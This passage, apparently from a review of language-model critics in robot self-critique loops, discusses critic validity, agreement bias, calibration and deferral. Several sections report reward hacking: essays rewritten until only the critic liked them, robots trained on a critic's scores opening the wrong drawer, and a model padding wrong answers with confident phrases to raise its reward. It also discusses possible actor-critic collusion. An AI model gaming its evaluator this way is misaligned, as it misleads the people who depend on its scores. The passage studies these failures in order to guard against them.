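Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on corrections from 0.39 to 0.48 and on reasons from 0.39 to 0.55, but lowered its score on detecting errors from 0.50 to 0.40. A developer who adds examples to improve a critic's advice should therefore check whether the critic has become worse at detecting errors.

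### Models that rate their own conversations

In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) compared models' ratings of human-robot conversations with the participants' own ratings. They used Google Translate to translate transcripts of Irfan and colleagues' 25 recorded conversations from Swedish, then told each model that it was the robot. Each model filled in the participants' questionnaire, reworded from the robot's perspective. For example, "I enjoyed talking with the robot" became "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me."

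GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each rated every conversation five times. The models made 1,522 evaluations in total, including further tests on other questionnaires and inputs. The table gives correlations with the participants' own answers for the models, for the three raters who had watched the videos, and for VADER, a simple program that scores text by its positive and negative words.

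| What participants reported | Five models | VADER | Three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.46 to 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Satisfaction | 0.18 to 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Interest | 0.34 to 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Comfort (strangeness, reversed) | −0.67 to −0.44 | −0.27 | 0.42 |

The best model agreed with the participants on enjoyment more closely than the human raters did. The comparison is rough, because the raters gave a single overall score and Irfan and colleagues used a different type of correlation. With only 25 people, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.87. VADER did almost as well as the best model, so most of the models' success on enjoyment may come from detecting cheerful words. The models seem to add more on interest, where counting words worked less well.

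The comfort row appears to be a clear case of reliability without validity. The two Claude models gave nearly the same scores every time (ICCs of at least 0.99), yet the people they rated as most comfortable tended to report the least comfort. Some of this consistency comes from the low temperature setting Lockwood and colleagues used to limit variation in the answers. But the ICCs stayed above 0.90 at moderate temperatures, and changing the order of the questions or the robot's persona made no significant difference.

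Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o also filled in two standard questionnaires about qualities such as warmth and likeability, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.84. This agreement doesn't show that the scores are valid, because the participants never answered those questionnaires and both models could have been making the same mistakes.

### Was the strangeness question scored backwards?

The negative correlations for comfort may come from a scoring error and need checking before anyone relies on them. Participants rated the statement "It felt strange talking to the robot," so a high rating meant discomfort. To get comfort scores, researchers have to reverse the ratings, so that 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2. If someone skipped this step or did it twice, a model that judged comfort well would show a negative correlation.

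Lockwood and colleagues describe the item as reverse-coded. The page for the *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES) Dataset* (2024) gives the wording of the question but not whether the stored answers are already reversed. The average in Lockwood and colleagues' results doesn't show this either, because it is exactly 3.00, the middle of the five-point scale, and reversing the answers would leave it unchanged.

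Several other results point to a mistake:

- **The original analysis.** Irfan and colleagues found that, after reversal, the four questions went together well. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a set of questions agrees, was 0.84, and it fell if they left any question out. This implies an average correlation of about 0.57 between questions, so people who enjoyed the conversation more also tended to find it less strange.
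- **The size of the effect.** Lockwood and colleagues think the models confused engagement with comfort. Suppose a model did this completely and gave both the same score, which had a correlation of 0.72 with people's enjoyment. If people's enjoyment and comfort had a correlation of 0.57, the model's score would probably have a correlation of around +0.4 with comfort. It could not mathematically be lower than −0.16.
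- **The word-counting program.** VADER has no concept of comfort, but its correlation with comfort was also negative. Although that result was not statistically significant, it suggests that the sign may come from the participants' column and not from the models.
- **The artificial conversations.** Lockwood and colleagues also had models rate generated conversations that ranged from happy to hostile. The strangeness scores ran in exactly the opposite direction to the mood, which they counted as the same failure. But if a high score meant "strange," this is the right answer, since a hostile conversation should feel stranger than a happy one.

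None of this proves that there was a mix-up. Lockwood and colleagues point to seven participants who reported both high enjoyment and high strangeness, and a person can feel both. But if the strangeness column is reversed, those seven enjoyed the conversation and did not find it strange, and the models were right about them. The correlations for strangeness would then be +0.44 to +0.67, about as good as those for enjoyment.

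Until someone correlates the strangeness column with the enjoyment column, the negative correlations are weak evidence that models misread discomfort. Anyone with the data file could run this check in a few minutes.

On average, the models rated people's comfort 0.92 points higher than the participants did. A scoring mistake would not change this gap, because the participants' average is 3.00 whichever direction the scale is scored in. The models' ratings of overall quality don't depend on the strangeness question. They correlated weakly and negatively with the three raters' scores (−0.33 to −0.21), but none of these correlations was statistically significant.

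### Four live conversations

Lockwood and colleagues also ran a live test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Four members of their laboratory each talked with the robot for about eight minutes. After every turn, the person and the model separately rated the conversation, and both filled in the full questionnaires at the end. The model received transcripts and, for three of the people, camera images.

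This test measured strangeness directly, so its results don't depend on reversing any scores. People and the model gave the same average rating for enjoyment, 4.5 out of 5. For strangeness, people gave an average of 3.5 and the model gave 1.25.

Nearly all of that gap came from two people who talked with the robot about souls and consciousness. One of them rated the strangeness 2 at first and 5 by the fourth turn, while the model's rating stayed at 2. At the end, both people gave the maximum of 5 and the model gave the minimum of 1. The model seems to have treated their interest in the subject as a sign that they felt at ease.

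The model did detect discomfort when a person put it into words. The fourth participant, who had been playing a guessing game, suddenly refused to continue and told the robot, "I don't want to talk to you." The model lowered its enjoyment rating from 4 to 2 and raised strangeness from 1 to 3. This was only a pilot with four people, all of whom worked in the laboratory, but the result is consistent with the model relying on what people said and missing reactions they didn't voice.

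Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found something similar with dialogue agents that had no robot bodies. In *Words or Deeds?*, people played six-round games with these agents and could say what they would do before choosing whether to cooperate. Eight language models then predicted each choice. Reading the dialogue made the predictions more accurate when people kept their word and less accurate when they broke it, so overall it barely helped. This means a polite "No, that's fine" to a robot could easily mislead a critic that reads only the transcript.

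Camera images don't guarantee more accurate ratings. Lockwood and colleagues added emotion labels and pictures of faces to the 25 older transcripts, and neither made the comfort ratings more accurate. However, another model had inferred the emotions from the text and an image generator had made the faces, so the critic received no new evidence about how the person felt. Real measurements, such as where someone looks or how far away they stand, might help.

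### How newer models might do

The newest model tested in SHREC is Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the newest that Lockwood and colleagues tested are the Claude 4.5 models, all from 2025. No published study seems to have run either test on models from late 2026, which could do considerably better. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in October 2026, but all were open-weight, so they may not represent the strongest models.

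The best recent comparison is probably *RobotEQ*, where GPT-5.5 did much better than guessing but worse than people. However, its questions covered single actions in still images and did not require the model to follow a conversation. Newer models also do not always score higher. In SHREC, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the best score on spotting errors, 0.55, while the much newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.40.

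### Why CRISP could improve with a weak critic

GPT-4o, the critic in CRISP, did no better than guessing in SHREC at judging whether a robot had made a social error. Yet viewers preferred the gestures that CRISP had revised. These results are compatible because the critic in CRISP has a different task and better input.

CRISP's first-draft gestures usually had flaws, judging by their middling ratings. If most drafts need changing, a critic that asks for changes too often will still usually be right. Its usefulness then depends on the quality of its advice, and on SHREC the models were much closer to people at choosing a correction than at detecting an error. GPT-4o did not object to everything in CRISP, though, since the waving humanoid averaged far fewer replans than the limit allowed.

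CRISP also uses its critic to compare three joint angles and keep the one with the best score, so a critic that rates everything two points too high will still choose the same angle. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4V approved only 6% of good videos when it saw them alone, but when it saw a good video beside a faulty one, it preferred the good one 96% of the time.

This advantage disappears when the options are equal in quality. Given two good videos or two faulty ones, GPT-4V always rated one as perfect and the other as flawed. This is another reason to doubt the last few adjustments in CRISP's narrow search. CRISP's pass mark also relies on an absolute judgment, so a critic that scores too high could end the search too soon.

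Lim and colleagues also give their critic simpler material. The frames contain everything it needs to judge whether an arm is raised or a wrist has bent. In SHREC, the robot's error might be forgetting something the person mentioned earlier or starting to speak slightly too soon, and the clip may contain little evidence of either.

CRISP's results therefore show that a critique-and-revise loop can raise ratings without an accurate critic, but they are not evidence that GPT-4o can tell when a robot has behaved badly.

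### Is a gesture easier to judge than a feeling?

The two studies may disagree because models are better at judging whether a visible gesture matches a stated goal than at judging how a person felt. Some evidence supports this. CRISP did well when a person gave a clear command but worse when the person was sad or frightened. When Xia and colleagues trained a model to design signals for driverless vehicles, the critic's acceptance scores rose but its trust scores hardly moved. In the live test with the Nao, the model missed strong feelings of strangeness in two out of four people.

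Other results don't fit so well. GPT-4 with vision (GPT-4V) missed the robot forcing people aside in Wachowiak and colleagues' videos, even though this was clearly visible. GPT-4V also repeatedly criticized events that never happened in Guan and colleagues' videos. And although enjoyment is a feeling, the best model's ratings of it correlated at 0.72 with people's own ratings.

A better explanation may be that a critic does well when its input contains the evidence it needs and it interprets that evidence correctly. People who enjoy a conversation often say cheerful things, so their enjoyment appears in the transcript, but someone who finds a robot strange may say nothing about it. Similarly, a still frame can show a raised arm but not an awkward pause. This would also explain why written descriptions helped so much in 2024, since they put the important evidence in the prompt.

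None of these studies tested the hypothesis directly, because they used different models, people and questions. Researchers could test it fairly by filming a robot making the same set of gestures to several dozen people. Each person would report how the gesture made them feel, and separate observers would judge whether it matched its stated purpose. One critic would judge both from the same frames. The researchers would compare its accuracy on each question with how well people agreed with one another, since feelings may be harder for everyone to judge. They could then repeat the test with audio and a record of the person's gaze. If the critic became almost as accurate about feelings as about purpose, it would mainly have lacked evidence, and better sensors would help more than a better model.

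## When the critic approves what it should reject

When the critic in a self-critique loop approves a rude greeting, the loop ends and the robot greets someone with it. If the critic rejects a good greeting instead, the actor tries again, which takes some extra time.

Critic-actor collusion occurs when bad behavior gets past both the actor and the critic, and it doesn't require either model to intend it. The two may share blind spots, so the critic misses the same faults as the actor. The critic may also have a general tendency to approve, known as agreement bias. Or repeated revision may select for behavior that the critic overrates, which is a form of reward hacking.

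No published study seems to have found the actor and critic of a social robot colluding on purpose. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) models robots that collude when they stand to gain, but this is an assumption, not something observed in real robots. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reserves the word "collusion" for agents that communicate, openly or implicitly, so shared errors alone would not count. An actor and critic exchange text, which gives them a way to collude, but the failures researchers have measured have simpler explanations.

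### How much gets through

Suppose 20 of every 100 actions a robot proposes are rude. A critic that misses 30% of the rude actions approves 6 of them, and one that misses 80% approves 16. If both critics also approve all 80 polite actions, rude ones make up 7% of the actions the first critic approves and 17% of those the second approves.

A loop then gives each rejected action more chances. If every revision is still rude and each has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is

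1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

If a critic has a 30% chance of wrongly approving each faulty version of a behavior, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 83% after five attempts and 97% after ten. Real attempts aren't independent. If the critic reliably spots a fault, it will also reject later versions with the same fault, and the chance stays nearer 30%. If the criticism teaches the actor how to hide the fault, the chance after five attempts could exceed 83%.

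Suppose the actor handles a situation well only one time in ten and is rude the rest of the time, and the critic approves 90% of good behavior and 30% of rude behavior. Each attempt then has a 9% chance of being good and approved, and a 27% chance of being rude and approved. Three-quarters of approved behavior will therefore be rude, however many attempts the loop allows. The same critic therefore does far more harm in situations that the actor finds difficult, such as responding to a frightened person.

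Choosing the highest of several scores adds another error. CRISP, by Lim and colleagues, scores three joint angles per round and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose every candidate deserves a 6, and the critic's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of three scores will average 6.8, the highest of five 7.2 and the highest of ten 7.5, although all the candidates are equally good. A single candidate has a 2% chance of reaching the pass mark of 8 by luck. Over five rounds of three candidates, the chance that at least one reaches it is 29%.

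When the candidates do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real:

Expected quality of the winner = m + λ(s − m)

If the candidates' average quality is 6, the winner's score is 8, and half of the variation in scores comes from real differences in quality, the winner's expected quality is 7, so its score is inflated by 1 point. A fresh score from a critic with independent errors would remove this inflation.

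### A tendency to approve

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, July 2025), the main study of agreement bias, tested models from more than 13 families as critics of software agents. The agents attempted about 1,300 tasks on imitation websites and a desktop computer, such as adding the cheapest phone case of a certain type to a shopping cart. Each critic saw the screenshots and actions from an attempt and labeled it a success, a partial success or a failure. Scripts that checked the outcome supplied the correct answers.

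The table shows the results for five of the models, as percentages. "Criteria first" refers to the remedy described below.

| Critic | Failures detected | Failures detected, criteria first | Successes approved | Successes approved, criteria first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34 | 51 | 96 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 65 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 78 | 90 | 87 |
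| GPT-5 | 78 | 87 | 86 | 85 |

Andrade and colleagues say failure detection is as low as 50%, but four models in their results fall between 34% and 44%. If models detected rudeness at the same rates, which nobody has tested, Gemini 2.5 Lite would approve 13 of the 20 rude actions in the earlier example and GPT-5 would approve 4.

The bias appeared even when the actor and critic were different models. The web agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and critics from the GPT and Qwen families also approved too many of its failures. A stronger critic reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

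Asking repeatedly didn't help either. On the website tasks, a majority vote over eight answers raised failure detection only from 47% to 48%. When a critic is wrong about half the time on failed attempts, the majority is wrong about as often. Asking for a plain yes or no lowered detection to 36%. That is a concern for CRISP because its critic in effect makes a yes-or-no decision, ending the process whenever it finds nothing to criticize.

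Models that judge robots make similar mistakes. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a small vision-language model too often judged that a robot had succeeded. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the number of failures it approved. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, scoring robots both too high and too low. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, but only two out of five to one that had opened a drawer as instructed.

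Some critics are too strict, and the evidence closest to social norms points that way. *The Culture Within* (2026) used two models to judge whether written answers followed a documented cultural norm. The models approved about 49% of the answers, while people approved 59%, and the model was stricter in about 86% of disagreements. The check used only 105 human judgments. Still, this result and the GPT-4V critic that objected to nearly every household video suggest that developers should measure whether their own critic is too strict or too lenient before they correct it, because a remedy for approving too much would make an overly strict critic worse.

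### Stating the criteria first

Andrade and colleagues found that critics often knew what good behavior looked like but didn't use that knowledge once they had seen an attempt. Instead, the critics wrote reasons why the flawed attempt was acceptable. The remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgment into two prompts:

1. The critic sees the task and the opening screenshot, but not what the agent did. It describes what good behavior would involve.
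2. The critic receives its own description together with the full record, and judges the attempt.

For a robot in a corridor, the first prompt might say only that a person carrying boxes is walking towards it. The critic might answer that the robot should move aside early and not expect the person to look up. The critic would then have a reason to reject a cheerful wave from the middle of the corridor. If it saw the wave first, it might consider only how well the robot waved. Asking for the criteria and the judgment in one prompt worked less well, because the models tended to fit their criteria to the behavior they were shown.

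The two-step method raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. It also helped the agent that received the criticism, which completed 45% of the website tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary critic and 54% with the two-step critic.

Andrade and colleagues also tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to fit a hook into a stand and hang a wrench on it. The critic checked progress at intervals and could make the controller replan its next movements. The arm completed the task in 12 of 50 trials (24%) without a critic, 8 of 50 (16%) with an ordinary critic and 16 of 50 (32%) with the two-step critic. These differences could easily be due to chance. The ordinary critic helped the arm finish at least one half of the task more often, but the arm rarely finished both.

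None of these tasks was social. A wrench either hangs from the hook or doesn't, and most people would agree on which phone case is cheapest. But people want different things from a robot when they are sad, so a critic that settles on one response in advance may reject another that the person would have liked. The critic could avoid some of these mistakes by listing several acceptable responses or starting from criteria that the people around the robot supplied.

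The two-step critic also uses more tokens (the units of text that models process). On the websites, the agent and critic together used 2.2 times as many as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for an ordinary critic. Most critics also approved slightly fewer genuine successes. Some of those rejections were reasonable, because the scripts had passed agents that bought the first product in the list without checking that it was the cheapest. The extra tokens are probably worthwhile for a loop that runs offline. A robot in conversation could prepare the criteria when it enters a room, before it needs a judgment.

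### Critics that make the same mistakes

A developer could also require two different models to approve each behavior. If each misses 30% of rude actions and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%. But models trained on similar material tend to make similar mistakes. If m is the share each critic misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

Share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

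Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for models that chose the better of two written answers. On one test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.56, the two critics in the example would both miss 21% of rude actions. Adding the second critic would cut the rude actions that get through from 6 per 100 to about 4, compared with 2 if the critics' errors were independent.

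Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five open-weight models, whose errors have an average correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models are equivalent to only 1.4. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer, but the developer made little difference for the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Errors were much less correlated between a leading model and a small open-weight one, at 0.07 on average, but adding weaker judges to the panel lowered its accuracy on one test and raised it on another.

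The overlap depends on the task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked other agents' work against written requirements. Their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%. These percentages aren't adjusted for the overlap expected by chance, so they can't be compared directly with the 7.7. But they suggest that a second model could be more useful when both critics have a detailed checklist. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation for judgments of robot manners.

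*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. A lightweight reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

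CRISP uses GPT-4o in both roles, so an easy first test would be to replace the critic with a strong model from another developer. This would add little delay. Keeping GPT-4o as a second critic would roughly double the number of calls and reject more good behavior, because either critic could block it.

### Essays that improved only for their critic

Pan, He and colleagues showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) that a critic's scores can drift away from people's without any training. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The researchers ran this with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. Three people then scored each version using the same guidelines as the model, without seeing the earlier versions.

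With GPT-3.5, the critic and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The critic's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human raters saw little improvement after the first rewrite, and sometimes a decline. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but human ratings of its later drafts rose.

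The conversation history seems to have caused much of the inflation. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to people's. Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the critic could see. When both saw the same number, the critic's scores diverged from people's, more so with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They think a shared history leads both copies to misread the guidelines in the same way.

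This supports hiding earlier drafts and criticisms from the critic, which takes almost no effort. The general algorithm for a social self-critique loop already hides them, and so does CRISP when its critic judges a whole gesture. However, a critic without the history may ask the actor to undo a change requested in an earlier round. Developers can reduce that risk by letting the actor see the history.

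The benefit may also be small in newer models. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work in a fresh session, Song found no significant improvement over a review in the original conversation. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, it scored 28.6% in the fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation. The comparison is imperfect because the fresh session also left out the original request, and Song had to discard one set of records whose origin was uncertain. Hiding the history is still worth doing, but it can't give the critic knowledge that the model lacks.

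### Robots trained on a critic's scores

A robot trained on a critic's scores finds more of the critic's mistakes than one that only revises its behavior a few times. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model gave a simulated robot increasing rewards even though the robot never completed its assembly task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the rewards, most failures also involved robots earning reward without completing the task.

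Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack* that a robot can succeed more often while also making more of the mistakes its critic should reject. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a model that judges robot videos. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When they ran the trained controllers on a real arm, it opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training. With controllers trained instead on whether the correct drawer had opened, the arm opened the wrong one in 10.0% of trials.

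Robometer looked accurate beforehand. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But little happened in most of the failed attempts. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

The usual form of this training also penalizes moving too far from the original behavior. In the ideal case, it changes how often each outcome occurs as follows:

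New share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

A larger β keeps the robot closer to its original behavior. Suppose 20% of a robot's greetings are friendly, 15% are showy and intrusive, and 65% are barely noticeable. The critic scores them 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 on average, and β is 0.5. After training, friendly greetings rise to 39% and intrusive ones to 24%. The critic correctly ranked the friendly greetings highest, but the intrusive ones still became more common because they scored much higher than the barely noticeable ones.

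Developers can check for this problem before training by collecting greetings from the untrained robot, asking people to mark the intrusive ones, and seeing whether the critic scores those above the greetings they would replace. Luo and colleagues used this method to predict in which of three block arrangements training would increase errors. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% after training, and it did not rise in the other two.

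They also fixed the scoring of the drawer task by digitally returning every object that the instruction didn't mention to its starting position and scoring each video again, so that opening the wrong drawer earned no points. A developer could hide a robot's light display from the critic to see whether the lights were raising the score, but would have no equally simple way to edit out a rude or intrusive manner.

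Averaging several critics doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on math problems, rewarding it according to its own estimate of whether each answer was correct. Accuracy climbed from about 30% to above 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun padding wrong answers with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer." The same collapse occurred when four different models judged the answers together.

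If developers trained a robot on CRISP's approved gestures, a flaw that affects one gesture today could spread to all of them. A flawed lesson stored in a robot's memory could have a similar effect without retraining.

### Keeping the critic fixed

If training changes the critic along with the actor, the critic's standards can shift. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied this in a model that scores the images it creates, using a fixed set of good and bad images to test the critic. When the generator and critic shared weights, the chance that the critic ranked a good image above a bad one fell from 81% to 63% during training. When they froze the critic, the chance stayed at 81%.

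But the frozen critic became less useful as the images changed. The correlation between its scores and those of three outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Updating the critic with its own judgments of the new images brought only brief recoveries, each weaker than the last. The successful method was to freeze the critic after a short warm-up and have the outside models score a sixteenth of the images.

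With a fixed critic, a score of 8 means the same in March as in June, but the critic's errors are fixed too, and the actor has longer to find them. Fixing the critic also keeps the developer on an older model when a better one may be available. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) notes that no study has compared how well critics work at different degrees of independence from the actor, so developers have little guidance on when to replace one.

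### Training a critic for one actor

Other work does the opposite and adapts the critic to the actor. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (August 2026) argued that a criticism is useful only if the actor can act on it. Telling a robot without a face to look warmer doesn't help, even if the comment is accurate. They rewarded a critic when it identified a real weakness, the actor followed the advice, and that aspect of the work improved.

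Their tasks were creative writing and research reports, and the actor was Qwen3-8B, a small language model. It revised the same first drafts under different conditions, starting from an average score of 72.33 out of 100:

| Feedback given to the actor | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt | +0.97 |
| Criticism of a different text | +0.55 |
| Criticism from an untrained model with 120 billion parameters | +1.49 |
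| Criticism from the trained critic with 8 billion parameters | +2.78 |

This comparison includes the control that the CRISP study lacked, a second attempt without criticism. Trying again accounted for about a third of the trained critic's gain, so most of the benefit came from the criticism.

The critic also worked best with the actor it had trained with. Kim and colleagues used three critics to produce training data for Qwen3-8B. The critic adapted to Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for a critic adapted to a smaller Qwen model and 2.29 for one adapted to a small Llama model. Updating the critic and actor in turn added another 0.76 points. In a small check with 50 writing prompts, people preferred the trained critic's result to the much larger critic's by 35 to 7, with 7 ties.

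Adapting a critic this closely could also encourage collusion. The critic gets a higher reward when the actor follows its advice, so it may learn to request easy changes that another model will score well. Kim and colleagues guard against this by requiring a real weakness and a real improvement, but a model judges whether both are present. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the same best candidate as that model for 89.5% of prompts. Because leading models share many errors, this agreement is weaker evidence than the human preferences. The method also needs training runs and has not been tried on a robot.

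### Checking a sample with people

All these remedies still use models to judge models, so they can't reveal an error that every model makes. A little trusted information can help a lot. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse on mathematics problems by giving the critic the correct answer for only 1% of them. Manners have no set of correct answers, so a social robot would need ratings from people, preferably those who encounter it.

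Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behavior and found that cheaper judgments generally say less about whether the robot did what people wanted. They propose scoring the robot before and after training with both the critic it trained on and a panel of judges it never trained on:

Share of the gain that transfers = panel's gain / critic's gain

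If the critic's average score rises from 5 to 8 while people's ratings on the same scale rise from 5 to 6, only a third of the gain is real by people's standards. This ratio of people's gain to the critic's is unreliable when the critic's gain is small, so Wan and colleagues recommend also reporting both gains.

Checking the critic's approvals mainly takes people's time. In the earlier example, the critic misses 30% of rude actions, and 7% of the actions it approves are rude. If people checked 100 approved actions, they would find about seven rude ones, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. With three raters for each action, that takes 300 ratings. The sample should also include some rejected actions, or the developer won't know how much good behavior the critic is blocking.

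*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) explains that once an actor stops making a certain mistake, fresh samples no longer contain it, so they can't show whether the critic would still catch it. If a new actor brings the mistake back, a critic that passed every recent check may approve it. Developers can guard against this with little effort by keeping a file of old failures, such as a robot cutting between two people who are talking, and running the critic on it whenever they change the actor or the critic.

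## Overconfidence and the choice to act, wait or ask

When a critic's confidence in its judgment of a behavior is low, the robot can wait, gather more evidence or ask a person instead of acting on that judgment. Researchers call this deferral. It helps only if the critic's confidence is low in the cases it gets wrong, so a robot with an overconfident critic rarely defers when it should.

### What calibration means

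A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a critic estimates whether each of 100 people near a trash-collecting robot wants to use it. For 50 of them it gives a 90% chance, but only 35 (70%) do. For the other 50 it gives 60%, and 30 (60%) do. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps across groups, weighted by their size:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |actual share − stated confidence|

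Here it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, and all of it comes from overconfidence in the first group.

That error can change what the robot does. Bu and colleagues, who built the café robot, give a rule that a fully worked-out version of such a system could follow. The robot should approach if the chance p that the person wants it to is high enough:

p > cost of intruding / (value of a success + cost of a missed person + cost of intruding)

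Suppose a success is worth 1, a missed person costs 1 and an intrusion costs 8. The robot should then approach only if p is above 0.8. If it can also ask, at a cost of 1, its choices have these expected values:

| Choice | With the true chance, 70% | With the critic's estimate, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | −1.7 | 0.1 |
| Ask first | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Leave | −0.7 | −0.9 |

Asking is the best choice, but the overconfident critic makes approaching look better.

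Good calibration isn't enough either. A critic that gave each of the 100 people a 65% chance of wanting the robot would have no calibration error, because 65 of them do, but its estimates wouldn't help the robot decide whom to approach.

Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) measured both qualities in a study of how well a VLM anticipates people's actions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first-person kitchen videos and had it predict what the person would do next. They ran it five times per video and combined the answers in three ways. None of the combinations had a lower calibration error for the top answer than a single run, but the one with the highest error was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer therefore needs to test a confidence score for the decision it will control.

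One remedy is to correct the scores afterwards. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used Platt scaling, which fits a curve that maps a model's stated confidence to its actual success rate. In the café example, such a curve would lower the stated confidence from 90% to about 70%. Fitting the curve requires cases with known outcomes, and nobody has reported checking the confidence scores in *NormGym* against such cases.

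### An unsure model or an unclear person

A critic can be unsure for two reasons. The model may have missed a clear wave, in which case a better model or camera would help. Or the person may have glanced at the robot for half a second and kept eating, and even an expert couldn't tell what that meant. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. A stronger model can't remove aleatoric uncertainty, but seeing what the person does next might.

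*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes detecting ambiguity by adding different clarifications to the input and checking whether the answer changes. For the café robot, a developer could ask the model what the robot should do if the person had noticed it, and again if they hadn't. If the answers differ, the robot needs to find out whether the person noticed it.

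Another approach is to compare answers from different models. According to *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), disagreement among one model's repeated answers mostly reveals ambiguity in the input, while disagreement between models reveals the models' own limits. Bu and colleagues label disagreement among five answers from one model as epistemic, meaning that it comes from the model's limits. It probably reflects both ambiguity and the model's limits. It also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, just as self-ratings of a conversation can be consistent but invalid.

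Some disagreement is harmless. A critic split between two acceptable actions, like those Wang and colleagues collected for *MAction-SocialNav*, has no reason to ask.

### The café robot

Bu and colleagues' December 2025 study began with a trash barrel on wheels in a university café. A researcher posing as a student with a laptop steered it for one or two hours a day over five days. The researcher sent it up to people who looked busy, sometimes from behind, to record refusals as well as welcomes. The encounters lasted 13 seconds on average.

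Two experts then watched the recordings in two-second steps and marked whether the robot should approach, leave or keep probing, which meant continuing its current behavior to draw out more evidence. They agreed well on when a decision became possible (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). When the experts differed, the researchers used the earlier time, which favors a robot that acts sooner.

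The automatic version ran only on recordings. Its first stage, the detector of gaze and distance, triggers calls to the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It picked the right moment for 43 of the 53 people in 30 test encounters, while a detector that used distance alone did so for 18. Model calls fell from 487 to 129, a factor of 3.8, though the paper describes the drop as an order of magnitude. Each of those 129 calls involves seven or eight requests to the model, so a live robot could still be slow.

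In the second stage, the model processes the clip five times and generates five descriptions of the person's behavior. Bu and colleagues compared two ways of combining them.

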